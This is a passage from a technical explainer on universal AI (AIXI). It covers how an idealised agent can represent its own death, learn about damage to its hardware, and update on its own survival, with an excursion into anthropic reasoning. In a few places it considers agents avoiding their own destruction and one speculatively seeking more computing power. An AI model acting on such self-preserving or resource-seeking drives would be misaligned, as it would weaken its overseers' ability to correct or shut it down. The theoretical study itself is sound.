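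The specialist has a good case, at least about the robot's choices. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that a black screen gives a reward of 0, and that the robot currently receives 0.8 per step. It thinks dropping the anvil has a 1% chance of causing a permanent black screen, a 1% chance of causing a permanent reward of 1, and a 98% chance of changing nothing. Dropping the anvil would then lower its expected reward by 0.006 per step, so it has no reason to try unless it badly wants to know what happens. Because even a weak expectation of death can be enough to deter the robot, Bensinger's argument that AIXI would never strongly expect death proves less than it seems to.

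However, the robot's caution depends on how much it already earns. If it earned only 0.3 per step, the same beliefs would make the anvil look like a good bet, with an average gain of 0.004 per step. It would be gambling on a paradise for which it has no evidence. It is also unclear where the 1% would come from, because in the robot's experience darkness has always ended when someone took off the lens cap or switched on the lights.

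The reply also doesn't quite describe a belief in death. A robot that expects to see a black screen for ever expects to go on existing and choosing actions, even if none of them makes any difference. The hypothesis can still guide the robot's choices in much the way that a belief in death would.

### Working out what it would have done

Wyeth and Hutter found a fairly small change that lets AIXI learn about damage to its own computer. Wyeth illustrates the problem with an example from Samuel Alexander, in which a robot cleans up the site of a nuclear disaster. Some rooms contain enough radiation to flip bits in the robot's computer and make it misbehave. Ordinary AIXI would never learn to stay out of these rooms and would keep going back in, each time planning to behave properly.

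The problem comes from how AIXI treats its past actions. Its definition specifies what it does after actions it chose, but not after actions it would never have chosen. The obvious way to fill this gap is to have AIXI act as if someone else had chosen its past actions and then handed over control. Someone else's mistakes are no evidence about how the environment works, so AIXI learns nothing from them about radiation.

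Off-policy AIXI, which Wyeth now calls hardened AIXI, ignores the recorded actions and reconstructs its own:

1. It works out which action it would have taken at step 1, before any percepts.
2. It combines that action with the percept it really received, works out what it would have done at step 2, and continues in this way up to the present.
3. It updates its hypotheses on this rebuilt history and picks its next action.

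In symbols, if e stands for the real percepts and a* for the reconstructed actions, then

$$a^*_t = \pi^{\text{AIXI}}(a^*_1 e_1 \ldots a^*_{t-1} e_{t-1})$$

Suppose a robot tries to raise its left arm three times, and at step 2 an engineer holds a magnet against one of its chips.

| Step | Magnet | Recorded action | Reconstructed action | Arm the camera shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Left | Left | Left |
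| 2 | Yes | Right | Left | Right |
| 3 | No | Left | Left | Left |

If the robot relies on the recorded actions, its arms have always moved as instructed and there is nothing to explain. If it relies on the reconstructed actions, something went wrong at step 2, and after a few more trials the simplest explanation will be that a magnet near that chip swaps the arms. The robot treats this as a fact about its environment, like a faulty button on a controller.

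Wyeth proved a theorem about this. Let μ be an environment, and let f be a rule that gives the probability of each action coming out when the agent attempts a particular one. Let μ_f be the environment that results from building the corruption into μ, so that it takes attempted actions as input. Then off-policy AIXI, acting in μ while f corrupts its actions, has exactly the same probability of producing any given string of percepts as ordinary, uncorrupted AIXI acting in μ_f. The two therefore expect the same reward:

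$$V_{\mu}^{\,f \circ \pi_{\text{off}}} = V_{\mu_f}^{\,\pi^{\text{AIXI}}}$$

If the corruption is computable, μ_f is in AIXI's hypothesis class, so AIXI can learn about it as it would about any other environment.

To extend this to the anvil, Wyeth assumes that engineers first teach the robot some physics and tamper with its computer in harmless, reversible ways. The robot comes to favour hypotheses in which the physics of its chips determines when its actions are corrupted. These hypotheses imply that crushing the chips would corrupt its actions permanently and perhaps end its rewards forever, so it leaves the anvil alone. This is a plausible informal argument, not a proof. The robot still does not believe that the chips produce its choices. It is like a driver who is sure he turned the wheel correctly and concludes that the steering has failed.

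Wyeth does not claim that this solves every problem of being part of the world. The argument needs a very good approximation of AIXI, and careful engineers to look after it early on. An approximation that received more computing power might see its earlier, worse choices as corrupted and seek still more computing power to prevent them. Wyeth could neither prove this nor rule it out. The robot learns that it depends on its computer only when something interferes with the computer, and it may be unable to work this out just by noticing that computers exist. It also seems unable to reason about why it is this observer rather than another.

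### Predicting one's own actions

A more direct way to include AIXI in its own model of the world is to have it predict its actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. It applies the simplicity prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so one hypothesis can cover both what the agent will see and what it will do. Joint AIXI could, in principle, expect its actions to stop. But it is also harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so part of the sequence it predicts comes from a process that is not among those hypotheses.

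This can go wrong in a very easy environment, where the percept copies the action. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it presses 1, and 0 if it presses 0. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, for some infinite sequence of presses, joint AIXI's predictor never converges on this rule, and the total probability it gives to the percepts that occur shrinks towards zero. AIXI's usual predictor avoids this problem because it takes the actions as given, and the copying rule has a fixed share of its prior, which the rule never loses.

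The bad sequence of presses must be uncomputable, and in the proof an adversary chooses it. Wyeth and Hutter considered the worst case because they could find no useful guarantee about the agent's own actions, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce such a sequence. It would have little reason to, since the best policy in this environment is to press 1 every time, and that sequence is very easy to predict.

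They also have a positive result that uses normalisation, which means rescaling the probabilities of the possible next symbols to add up to one. With normalisation, joint AIXI's predictor eventually learns any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, even if an adversary picks all the actions. They doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

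Together, the two results show that the predictor's long-run mistake in the copying environment is to give the possible percepts probabilities that add up to less than one. Rescaling leaves the ratio between the right percept and the wrong one unchanged, so it could not fix the problem if the predictor favoured the wrong percept in the long run. Some theorists interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. On that reading, joint AIXI could go on expecting death indefinitely in a world where nothing threatens it, which is the opposite of the mistake Yudkowsky predicted.

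### Agents that fit inside their own hypotheses

*Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) closes the gap between AIXI and its hypotheses by making the hypotheses more powerful. Every program may consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the likely output of other programs, including those that consult the same oracle. A program could try to create a paradox by asking the oracle what the program will print and then printing the opposite. *New papers on reflective oracles and agents*, a summary by MIRI, the research institute behind this work, explains that the oracle avoids this paradox by answering some questions at random.

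AIXI with a reflective oracle is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, and those environments can contain other agents just like it. This answers Bensinger's objection that two AIXIs could never fully understand each other. It is a weaker answer to the objection about learning from others' deaths, because reflective AIXI still treats its own actions as an input from outside the environment, so it could perfectly simulate an identical agent under the anvil without concluding anything about itself.

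*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduces Self-AIXI, an agent that keeps one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. At each step it picks the action that looks best given its predictions of its own later actions. It can therefore expect to act badly after certain percepts, such as those from a radioactive room, whereas AIXI always expects to act well. Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI, assuming that its own policy is among those it considers. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to construct a class of policies that satisfies this assumption.

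The proof also assumes that the agent judges untried actions sensibly, and Wyeth objects that this comes close to assuming the conclusion. In his example, an agent that swims very well wants to get from one island to another. Once in the water, it could swim or let itself sink. AIXI would jump in because it assumes that it will then swim. An agent that predicts its own actions may not be sure that it would swim, and if it never jumps, it never finds out. The same ability to doubt its own future actions would keep it out of the radioactive room, so Wyeth suspects that the trade-off is unavoidable.

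Wyeth has combined joint prediction with a reflective oracle in self-reflective AIXI, an agent that can handle the radiation without reconstructing its past actions. He also found that, with reflective oracles, it makes surprisingly little difference whether the agent starts with one set of hypotheses or two. Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is part of its world, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it is not. Wyeth offered a proof that self-reflective AIXI does nearly as well as possible if it trusts itself enough, but he has since marked the proof as broken.

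*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* goes furthest in including the agent in its own hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a whole universe that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts, so the agent's actions are evidence about everything else, including other agents. Two similar agents take less code to describe together than two unrelated ones, so a simplicity prior gives more weight to universes where the agent resembles its neighbours. The paper uses this to explain why two copies of an agent might cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The same reasoning should help an agent learn from others' deaths. If it saw a hundred similar robots stop for good under anvils, it would have some reason to expect its own history to end under one too.

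The agent can give some probability to its own death, because the probabilities of all the ways a history might continue can add up to less than one, and the shortfall is the probability that the history ends. But it can never be certain of its death, because whatever has happened to it, it must leave some chance that it will act again. To work out its best response, it must give nonzero probability to every finite history and to every action after it. Otherwise it could not predict what would follow from an action it was sure it would not take.

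## Can the end of the observation stream stand for death?

Ordinary AIXI also has missing probability of this kind, because some of the programs behind its hypotheses stop producing output. Hutter did not introduce it to represent death, and theorists disagree about whether it has anything to do with dying.

### Programs that stop

Suppose a predictor has only three hypotheses about a sequence of 0s and 1s. Program A, with a prior of 40%, prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for ever. Program B, with 20%, prints 0s for ever. Program C, with 40%, prints 0, then 1, and then nothing more. The predictor is certain that the sequence starts with 0, and it gives 80% to a start of 01, because A and C both print that. But it gives only 40% to 010 and 0% to 011, so the two possible continuations of 01 together get half the probability of 01 itself.

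A function that can lose probability in this way is a semimeasure. Write ν(x) for the probability that the sequence starts with the string x, and ε for the empty string. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, states two conditions:

$$\nu(\epsilon) \le 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \nu(x) \ge \sum_{a} \nu(xa)$$

where a runs over the possible next symbols. If both sides are equal in every case, ν is an ordinary probability measure.

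No algorithm can remedy this by leaving out programs like C. To approximate the simplicity prior, one must at least be able to list its hypotheses, but Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can tell which programs go on predicting for ever. For example, a program might look for a number with some property, print a 0 when it finds one, and then move on to the next property. If no number has the property it is looking for, the program will search for ever and print nothing more, but its output will not show whether the search is endless or just long. Leike uses programs of this kind to prove that, on at least one universal computer, removing every program that stops leaves a mixture that is not even limit computable.

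The simplicity prior therefore keeps them all. The prior loses some probability after every string, because some programs halt there and others get stuck in a loop (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011, *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*).

### Missing probability as a chance of dying

Martin and colleagues proposed that this missing probability is the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If the agent has the history h and takes action a, the semimeasure loss in environment ν is one minus the summed probabilities of the next percepts:

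$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid ha)$$

In the example with three programs, the loss after 01 is 50%. (Wyeth and Hutter define the loss without conditioning on the history, as ν(x) minus the sum of the ν(xa). That gives 0.4 here, and dividing by ν(01), which is 0.8, gives the 50%.)

It makes sense to call the end of the observation stream death, because AIXI's policy takes a history that ends in a percept and returns an action. If the next percept never comes, the agent never acts again. The definition is also very general, since for any sequence of death probabilities, infinitely many semimeasures have exactly those losses.

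The idea is also mathematically sound. Wyeth and Hutter prove that every semimeasure with ν(ε) = 1 corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability measure over finite and infinite sequences. In that measure, the probability that the sequence ends after x equals the unconditional loss at x. So when Xia, the defender of AIXI in Bensinger's dialogue, proposed admitting programs that halt, he was describing AIXI as Hutter had already defined it. This does not affect Bensinger's reply that simpler programs that carry on will outweigh those that halt.

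### Why losing probability is worth the same as a reward of zero

Another way to model death is as a trap, in which the agent receives the same percept for ever whatever it does. Martin and colleagues show that the two models come to the same thing for an agent that maximises reward. Starting from an environment μ that loses probability, they build a second environment, μ′:

1. Add a new percept, the death percept, with a reward of 0.
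2. Keep the probabilities of all the other percepts as they were.
3. Give the death percept whatever probability μ loses at that step.
4. Once the death percept has appeared, repeat it for ever.

The new environment loses no probability. The theorem is that every policy has the same value in μ′ as in μ. Apart from a constant factor, the value of a policy from step t onwards is

$$\sum_{k \ge t} \; \sum_{e_t \ldots e_k} \gamma_k \, r_k \, \mu(e_t \ldots e_k \mid \text{history and actions})$$

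where r is the reward at step k and γ is the weight the agent puts on that step. In μ′, a series of percepts without a death percept has the same probability as in μ, so it adds the same amount to the sum. A series that contains a death percept must also end with one, because death percepts repeat. Its latest reward is therefore 0 and it adds nothing. The two sums are equal.

This supports the AIXI specialist who saw no real difference between receiving no more percepts and looking at a black screen forever. The two hypotheses are different, but if the black screen gives a reward of 0, the agent's choices don't depend on which is true. Martin and colleagues conclude that an agent can deal with death effectively without explicitly representing it.

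The proof works only if the agent's value includes rewards it earned before the end. Hutter's original definition of value over an infinite future left these out. Leike and Hutter noticed that it counts rewards only in histories that never end, so it "conditions on surviving forever". In their example, one action gives a reward of 1 and then everything ends, while the other gives a tiny reward and the agent goes on forever without earning anything more. Under the original definition, the agent chooses the tiny reward. Leike and Hutter switched to a definition that adds up every reward the agent receives, but declined to enter the philosophical debate about whether an environment might really end.

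### Where the zero sits

Death gets a reward of 0 because of how the sum treats missing terms, not because anyone chose that value. Martin and colleagues consider an agent that knows its environment and always has at least one action whose value isn't zero. If no reward is negative, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it at once. If every reward is negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available, because 0 is then the highest value it can get.

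Adding the same amount to every reward shouldn't normally matter. Leike notes that one can rescale and shift rewards without changing the best policy, as long as the environment is a proper probability measure. To see what goes wrong otherwise, let S(t) be the probability that an agent following a given policy is still receiving percepts at step t. Adding d to every reward changes the value of that policy by

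$$d \sum_{t} \gamma_t \, S(t)$$

In an environment that never ends, S(t) is always 1 and every policy gains the same amount. In one that can end, policies that keep the agent going for longer gain more when d is positive and lose more when it is negative. Similarly, a rise in a monthly pension is worth more to someone who expects to live longer.

A designer can avoid this by adding an explicit death percept and shifting its reward along with all the others. Otherwise, the agent treats death as the worst outcome if rewards range from 0 to 1, and as the best if they range from −1 to 0.

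### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter write that they know of no strong arguments that the loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. They suggest another interpretation, in which program C is just a predictor that has run out of predictions. Similarly, a weather forecast that covers only the next five days does not imply that the weather will end after that.

A result by Lattimore and colleagues supports their doubt. There is an infinite sequence on which the loss of the simplicity prior repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 100%. To construct it, pick a number n and start with an empty string. Whenever adding some bit would give a string with a prior probability above 2⁻ⁿ, add the opposite bit instead. Each addition rules out strings with a total probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ, so the process must stop at some string z, whose two possible continuations have a total probability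 of at most 2/2ⁿ. But z is easy to describe using only this recipe and n, so its probability is at least about 1/n², ignoring a constant factor. For large n, nearly all the probability of z is therefore missing from its continuations. Joining many such strings together, with n growing fast enough, gives the infinite sequence. If the loss were a chance of death, then at infinitely many points in this sequence a predictor would be almost certain that it was about to die, even though the sequence never ends.

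This sequence is contrived, and no program could print it. On a sequence that some k-bit program does print, the loss has to shrink. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, cite a bound on the probability that the prior fails to assign to the correct next symbol. The loss is part of this missing probability, which totals at most about 0.69k plus a constant over the whole infinite sequence. The construction therefore shows that a large loss can occur where there is no danger, but not that AIXI would constantly assign a high probability to death.

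The observation stream can also continue after the robot is destroyed. If a program outputs a black screen forever after the anvil lands, no probability is missing, even though the robot is gone.

Part of the disagreement goes away if we separate the real environment from AIXI's beliefs about it. Martin and colleagues define death by the real environment's loss, or missing probability. This is hard to fault, since an agent that never receives another percept is finished. AIXI's loss is an average over its hypotheses. Some of these stop producing percepts because a simulated anvil has crushed a simulated computer, and others because a search got stuck. AIXI can therefore express its own death, but its total loss is a poor guide to how likely its hypotheses make that death.

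### Preparing for the worst

An agent that treats missing probability as ignorance still has to choose what to do. One approach uses a credal set, a set of probability distributions that all fit what the agent knows. For a semimeasure ν, Wyeth and Hutter use a set they call the core, which contains every ordinary distribution p with p(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A. In effect, it contains every way of dividing the missing probability at x among the infinite continuations of x. In the example with three programs, the 40% missing after 01 could all go to sequences that start with 010, all go to sequences that start with 011, or be split between the two.

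The Choquet integral turns such a set into a single value. Suppose an agent is about to receive a reward of either 1 or 2, and its beliefs give 50% to a reward of 2 and leave the rest unassigned. The agent works up through the possible rewards and, at each height, counts only the probability that is guaranteed to be there or higher. The reward is certain to reach 1, which contributes 1. It has a guaranteed 50% chance of going on to reach 2, which contributes another 0.5. The total is 1.5. For a payoff f that is never negative, the formula is

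$$\oint f \, d\nu = \int_0^\infty \nu(f \ge b)\, db$$

For the semimeasures relevant here, the Choquet integral equals the lowest expected payoff of any distribution in the core. In the example, the worst distribution puts all the unassigned 50% on the reward of 1. An agent that maximises the Choquet integral therefore assumes the worst about whatever its hypotheses leave open.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that if rewards are never negative and a reward of 0 is possible, this value equals the one Martin and colleagues use. The worst that can follow any history is then a reward of 0 forever, which is worth the same as death. So an agent could appear to fear death when it is only being cautious about gaps in its predictions.

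### The perilous environment

The interpretations differ when 0 is not a possible reward. In an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous", the agent has two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 and is safe. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the agent receives it. The reward at step t has a weight of 2⁻ᵗ, so always choosing action 1 has a value of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

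An agent that always chooses action 2 has a 2⁻ᵗ chance of receiving its payment at step t. If the missing probability is death, it otherwise gets nothing, and the policy is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} \cdot 2^{-t} \cdot 2 = \frac{2}{3}$$

If the agent assumes the worst about the missing probability, it fills the gap with the lowest possible reward, which is 1. At step t it then expects 2 with probability 2⁻ᵗ and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 2⁻ᵗ on average:

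$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t}\,(1 + 2^{-t}) = 1 + \frac{1}{3} = \frac{4}{3}$$

The core allows any continuation of actions and rewards, even one in which action 2 pays 1. Normalisation turns the 50% chance of each payment into 100%, so the policy is worth 2. Wyeth and Hutter calculate the figure of 2/3 and note that the Choquet value is higher. The other figures follow from their definitions.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Better policy |
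|---|---|---|---|
| Only endless histories count (Hutter's original definition) | 1 | 0 | Action 1 |
| Death, with credit for earlier rewards | 1 | 2/3 | Action 1 |
| Ignorance, filled with the worst rewards | 1 | 4/3 | Action 2 |
| Normalisation | 1 | 2 | Action 2 |

Which treatment is right matters a good deal because, if the endings are real, an agent that always chooses action 2 has a 1 in 1,024 chance of receiving its tenth payment.

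Subtracting 1 from every reward gives action 1 a reward of 0 and action 2 a reward of 1. If the missing probability is death, always choosing action 1 is worth 0 and always choosing action 2 is worth 1/3, so the agent switches to the dangerous action although the danger is the same as before. If the agent instead assigns the worst rewards to the missing probability, both values fall by 1, to 0 and 1/3, so their order stays the same.

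This favours the ignorance interpretation for anyone who thinks it shouldn't matter where the zero of the reward scale is. But someone who takes the endings literally can fairly reply that if the agent can really stop existing, it needs some point at which another step of life is no better than none, and a reward of 0 marks that point. Shifting the rewards would then change how good the agent's life is.

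Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory and admit that ignorance alone gives no reason to expect the worst. The Choquet integral has a computational advantage. If a program can approximate both a continuous utility function and the agent's beliefs about its history from below, it can also approximate the Choquet value from below. The value that treats the loss as death can lack this property when rewards may be negative. They note that this advantage does not directly improve the known approximations to AIXI.

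The death interpretation is also more flexible, because it lets a designer give any utility to a history that ends. For example, an agent might prefer to finish its work and be switched off rather than live through the worst possible future. The Choquet integral cannot represent this preference, because it assigns the finished history the same utility as if the worst possible future followed it.

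### Rescaling the loss away

Solomonoff preferred to normalise. His rule sets the probability of the empty string to 1 and then, for every string x and next symbol a,

$$\nu_{\text{norm}}(xa) = \nu_{\text{norm}}(x)\, \frac{\nu(xa)}{\sum_b \nu(xb)}$$

In the example with three programs, the normalised predictor gives 80% to a start of 01, as before, but is then certain that the next symbol is 0. Program C still contributes to the prediction until it stops producing symbols. Dropping C from the beginning and rescaling the priors of A and B would instead lower the probability of a start of 01 to 67%. Lattimore and colleagues find Solomonoff's rule the most attractive but accept that others are possible. Wyeth and Hutter see no canonical way to redistribute the lost probability.

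Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that normalising doesn't make predictions any worse on sequences from a computable source. It can also make them better on sequences that are only partly predictable. Suppose that every second bit repeats the one before it, while the other bits follow no rule. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalised predictor's probability for the repeated bits approaches 100%, whereas the plain predictor's can fail to. To show this failure, they double each bit of the awkward sequence described above, so that probability keeps going missing at the bits the pattern determines.

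The proof of the positive result relied on a theorem that its authors had shared only privately, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version. They instead prove the result using a game between two players who each assign probabilities to strings. The squares of the normalised predictor's errors on the patterned bits have a finite sum, so the errors shrink to zero, although for some patterns the sum of the errors themselves has no fixed limit. Bauwens and Kuznetsov also suspect that the plain predictor fails only for some versions of the simplicity prior.

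These results are probably the best evidence that a predictor should treat missing probability as a defect and repair it by normalising its hypotheses. But after normalisation, an agent that can die can no longer expect its percepts to stop. In the perilous environment, it would value action 2 just as highly if the chance of an ending were 99%. It could still expect a black screen with a reward of 0, but only if it has a hypothesis that predicts one.

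### Losing probability before the first percept

If probability that goes missing later can represent termination, perhaps probability missing at the start could represent never having existed. It could be missing at the empty string, since the definition allows ν(ε) to be less than 1, or at the first step. Wyeth and Hutter give an example of the second case in which ν(ε) is 1 but the two possible first bits have only a 25% chance each, so there is a 50% chance that the sequence is empty. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls semimeasures with ν(ε) = 1 "initially-normalized", and in these ν(x) can be taken literally as the probability that the sequence starts with x.

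In AIXI, a loss at the first step is a poor way to represent an agent that never existed, because in Hutter's loop the agent acts before it receives anything. An agent that acts once and receives nothing has existed briefly and then stopped. The size of the loss may also depend on that first action, and it would be odd if the chance that an agent never existed depended on what it did first.

Setting ν(ε) below 1 avoids this problem, because the probability is lost before any action. But this has the same effect on the agent's behaviour as lowering the hypothesis's prior. Suppose a hypothesis has a prior of 20% and ν(ε) = 0.5, and loses no other probability. Every history then has half the probability it otherwise would, so the hypothesis contributes exactly as much to the agent's predictions and expected rewards as it would with a prior of 10% and ν(ε) = 1.

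The two kinds of absence also differ in whether an agent can gain evidence for them. An agent can learn that its end may be near. For example, when the predictor with three programs sees 01, the probability of program C rises from 40% to 50%, because this start rules out program B. But an agent can never gain evidence for the hypothesis that no percept ever arrives, because any first percept eliminates it, and if none comes, there is no agent to update.

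## What follows if an agent counts only the histories in which it survives?

Each percept an agent receives slightly lowers the probability of the hypotheses under which the agent might have died, because the percept was less likely under those hypotheses.

Suppose an agent gives equal probability to two worlds that look exactly alike. One is safe, while in the other the agent has a 10% chance of dying at each step. In the safe world the agent is certain to survive 20 steps. In the risky world its chance is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If it does survive 20 steps, its probability for the risky world should be

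$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9^{20}}{0.5 \times 0.9^{20} + 0.5} \approx 0.11$$

| Steps survived | Probability of the risky world | Estimated chance of dying at the next step | Share of agents in the risky world still alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% | 35% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.1% | 12% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

This is ordinary Bayesian updating, and it gives the right answer. If 1,000 agents start in each world, after 20 steps about 122 are alive in the risky world and all 1,000 in the safe one, so about 11% of the survivors are in the risky world.

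Unusually, the agent can never observe the opposite evidence, which is its own death. Someone watching from outside has a 44% chance of seeing the agent die within 20 steps, which would prove that the world is risky, so they can't predict which way their estimate of the danger will move. The agent can predict that its own estimate won't rise. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only an existing observer can gather evidence.

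The 122 survivors in the risky world badly underestimate the next step's risk, putting it at 1.1% when it is 10%. But they have the same evidence as the 1,000 who are safe, so any rule that made them more cautious would also make the 1,000 needlessly cautious.

### What AIXI learns from surviving

Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI reasons in the same way. They compare a risky environment μ with its normalised version, in which the agent cannot die. Let w be the probability that AIXI gives to each environment, and let L be the chance of death in μ at the step the agent has just survived. The next percept then changes the ratio between the two as follows:

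$$\frac{w_\mu}{w_{\text{norm}}} \;\longrightarrow\; (1 - L)\,\frac{w_\mu}{w_{\text{norm}}}$$

In the example above, the factor is 0.9 at each step. The ratio can never rise, and it falls whenever AIXI survives a real risk, so the more danger AIXI lives through, the more it favours the safe version.

A second theorem shows that if μ is computable, AIXI's overall estimate of its chance of dying tends to zero "with μ-probability 1" for any sequence of actions. Martin and colleagues add that this happens whatever the true chance of death is.

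It is hard to say what this seemingly alarming result means in the world with a 10% risk, where the probability of surviving forever is zero and so no agent reaches the limit. The proof shows that the squared gaps between AIXI's predictions and those of the safe version, averaged using the probabilities of μ, have a finite sum. But in this world the histories that reach step t have a total probability of about 0.9ᵗ, so the sum would be finite even if AIXI's predictions never improved.

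The theorem does apply to worlds where an agent has some chance of living forever. Suppose the risk of death is 10% at the first step and halves at each step after that. The agent then has about an 81% chance of never dying, and if it never dies, its estimate of the risk tends to zero, as does the risk itself. This is true in general because, leaving aside histories with a total probability of zero, an agent survives forever only if the risks it meets have a finite sum, and risks with a finite sum must shrink to zero. So in the worlds where the theorem, read literally, applies, AIXI ends up being right about the risk.

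The middle of the proof, which uses the probabilities of the safe version, still supports a more worrying result. On histories that would be typical if death were impossible, AIXI's estimate of the risk does tend to zero. An agent that survived for an extraordinarily long time in the 10% world would therefore come to estimate its risk of death as almost zero, though only about one agent in 38,000 would last even 100 steps.

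AIXI's confidence also applies only to the path it takes. In an example from Martin and colleagues, an agent can stay where it is, which is safe, or jump off a cliff, which kills it. AIXI never jumps. Because staying put carries no risk in either version of the environment, L is zero at every step and the ratio stays where it started. AIXI becomes sure that it will go on living, but it keeps believing that the edge may be deadly. (Strictly, the jump has to leave some tiny chance of survival, or normalisation would have nothing to rescale.)

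This makes the theorems less of a threat to a cautious agent than to a reckless one. An agent that walks along the cliff edge in high winds every day will gradually lose its fear of the cliff, but one that stays well back will keep whatever fear was in its prior.

### The firing squad

All this assumes that an agent may treat its own survival as evidence, and some philosophers have denied this. The best-known test case comes from the philosopher John Leslie, who discussed it in *Universes* (1989). Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss. The prisoner should suspect that they meant to miss, even though he wouldn't be there to think about it if they hadn't missed.

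Suppose a smaller firing squad has three marksmen, each of whom misses by accident one time in ten. A bystander thinks beforehand that there is a 1% chance of a plot to spare the prisoner. If there is no plot, the chance that all three miss is one in 1,000. When the prisoner survives, the bystander's probability for a plot rises to about 91%.

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science, argued in the early 2000s that the prisoner can't reason like this. The prisoner could not have observed anything except his own survival, so Sober held that he must take it as given that he is alive to observe. He was then certain to find that he had survived, whether or not there was a plot, so the finding isn't evidence either way. Sober mainly wanted to rebut the argument that the universe must have a designer because its physical constants happen to allow life.

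This result is strange because the prisoner and the bystander could agree about every detail of the shooting and still disagree about how likely a plot was, with the prisoner at 1% and the bystander at 91%. Jonathan Weisberg replied in 2005 that Sober had put the wrong information into the background. One can also object that Sober's prisoner takes his survival as given when he makes the two likelihoods equal, but not when he sets his prior. The probability of a plot given that he survived is already 91%.

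Sober later accepted that the prisoner does have evidence of a plot. The prisoner was alive before the shots, and could have asked then how likely he was to survive under each hypothesis. Sober still thought the case of the physical constants was different, because nobody existed to ask the question before they were set. An agent that has been running for 20 steps is like the prisoner, whatever one thinks about the constants.

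Much of the appeal of Sober's position comes from an old comparison with fishing. If a net has six-inch holes, a catch of only large fish is no evidence that the pond lacks small ones. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, supposes instead that whoever made the net designed it to catch every fish in the pond. Then the size of the holes is good evidence that there are no small fish, even though the net still couldn't have caught any. The right conclusion depends on everything the angler knows, including how she came to have that net, and very little follows from the fact that she couldn't have caught anything else.

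### Do survivors underestimate catastrophes?

The same dispute arises about whole species. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who rely on the historical record systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy observers, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, because nobody can find a catastrophe in their own past that would have prevented them from existing.

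In their main example, a supervolcano erupts in half of all generations, and life survives only one eruption in ten. Each generation therefore has a 50% chance of no eruption, a 5% chance of an eruption that life survives, and a 45% chance of extinction. Of the generations that life survives, only 5 in 55, or one in 11, have an eruption. In the record that survivors find, eruptions will typically look 5.5 times rarer than they are.

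Thomas accepts this arithmetic but not the conclusion drawn from it. The calculation uses a known rate to predict what survivors will find, but someone who digs up the record has to infer the rate from what they found.

Take Jack, who lives in the eleventh generation and finds exactly one eruption in the record. He knows how deadly eruptions are, and to keep things simple he considers only two rates, 1/2 and 1/11. He has two pieces of evidence:

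| What Jack knows | Chance if the rate is 1/2 | Chance if the rate is 1/11 | Which rate it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life has survived 11 generations | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| There was one eruption, given that life survived | 39% | 9.9% | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

The second row is the anthropic shadow. Once Jack takes survival for granted, one eruption in 11 generations is evidence for a rate higher than 1/11. But his survival favours the lower rate so strongly that he should end up close to the rate he would have estimated directly from the record. Thomas compares ignoring the evidence from survival to base-rate neglect, as when a doctor interprets a test result without considering how common the disease is. He admits that he finds the exact position of Ćirković and colleagues unclear, so this may not be quite what they meant.

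Jack can also take the evidence in the opposite order, counting the eruptions first. Learning that none was fatal then gives him no more information about the rate, because each eruption had a one in ten chance of sparing life however often eruptions happen. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, makes the same criticism using an imaginary planet where the colour of the sky replaces survival.

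Thomas argues that Jack should estimate the rate of eruptions from the record, even though he could not have found a fatal one. He compares Jack with Jill, a Martian who has studied the Earth and knows everything that Jack knows about it. Jill would still have existed if an eruption had wiped out life on Earth, so her survival does not bias her evidence, and she should clearly estimate the rate from the record. The only relevant difference in what they know is that Jack knows "I am Jack" and Jill knows "I am Jill". Thomas sees no reason why either thought should be more likely at one rate of eruptions than at another. So Jack should agree with Jill, as the prisoner should agree with the bystander.

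Thomas expects some readers to object here, since on some theories the number of observers in a world affects how likely one is to be in it. But that would be a different argument, and it would apply to Jill as well.

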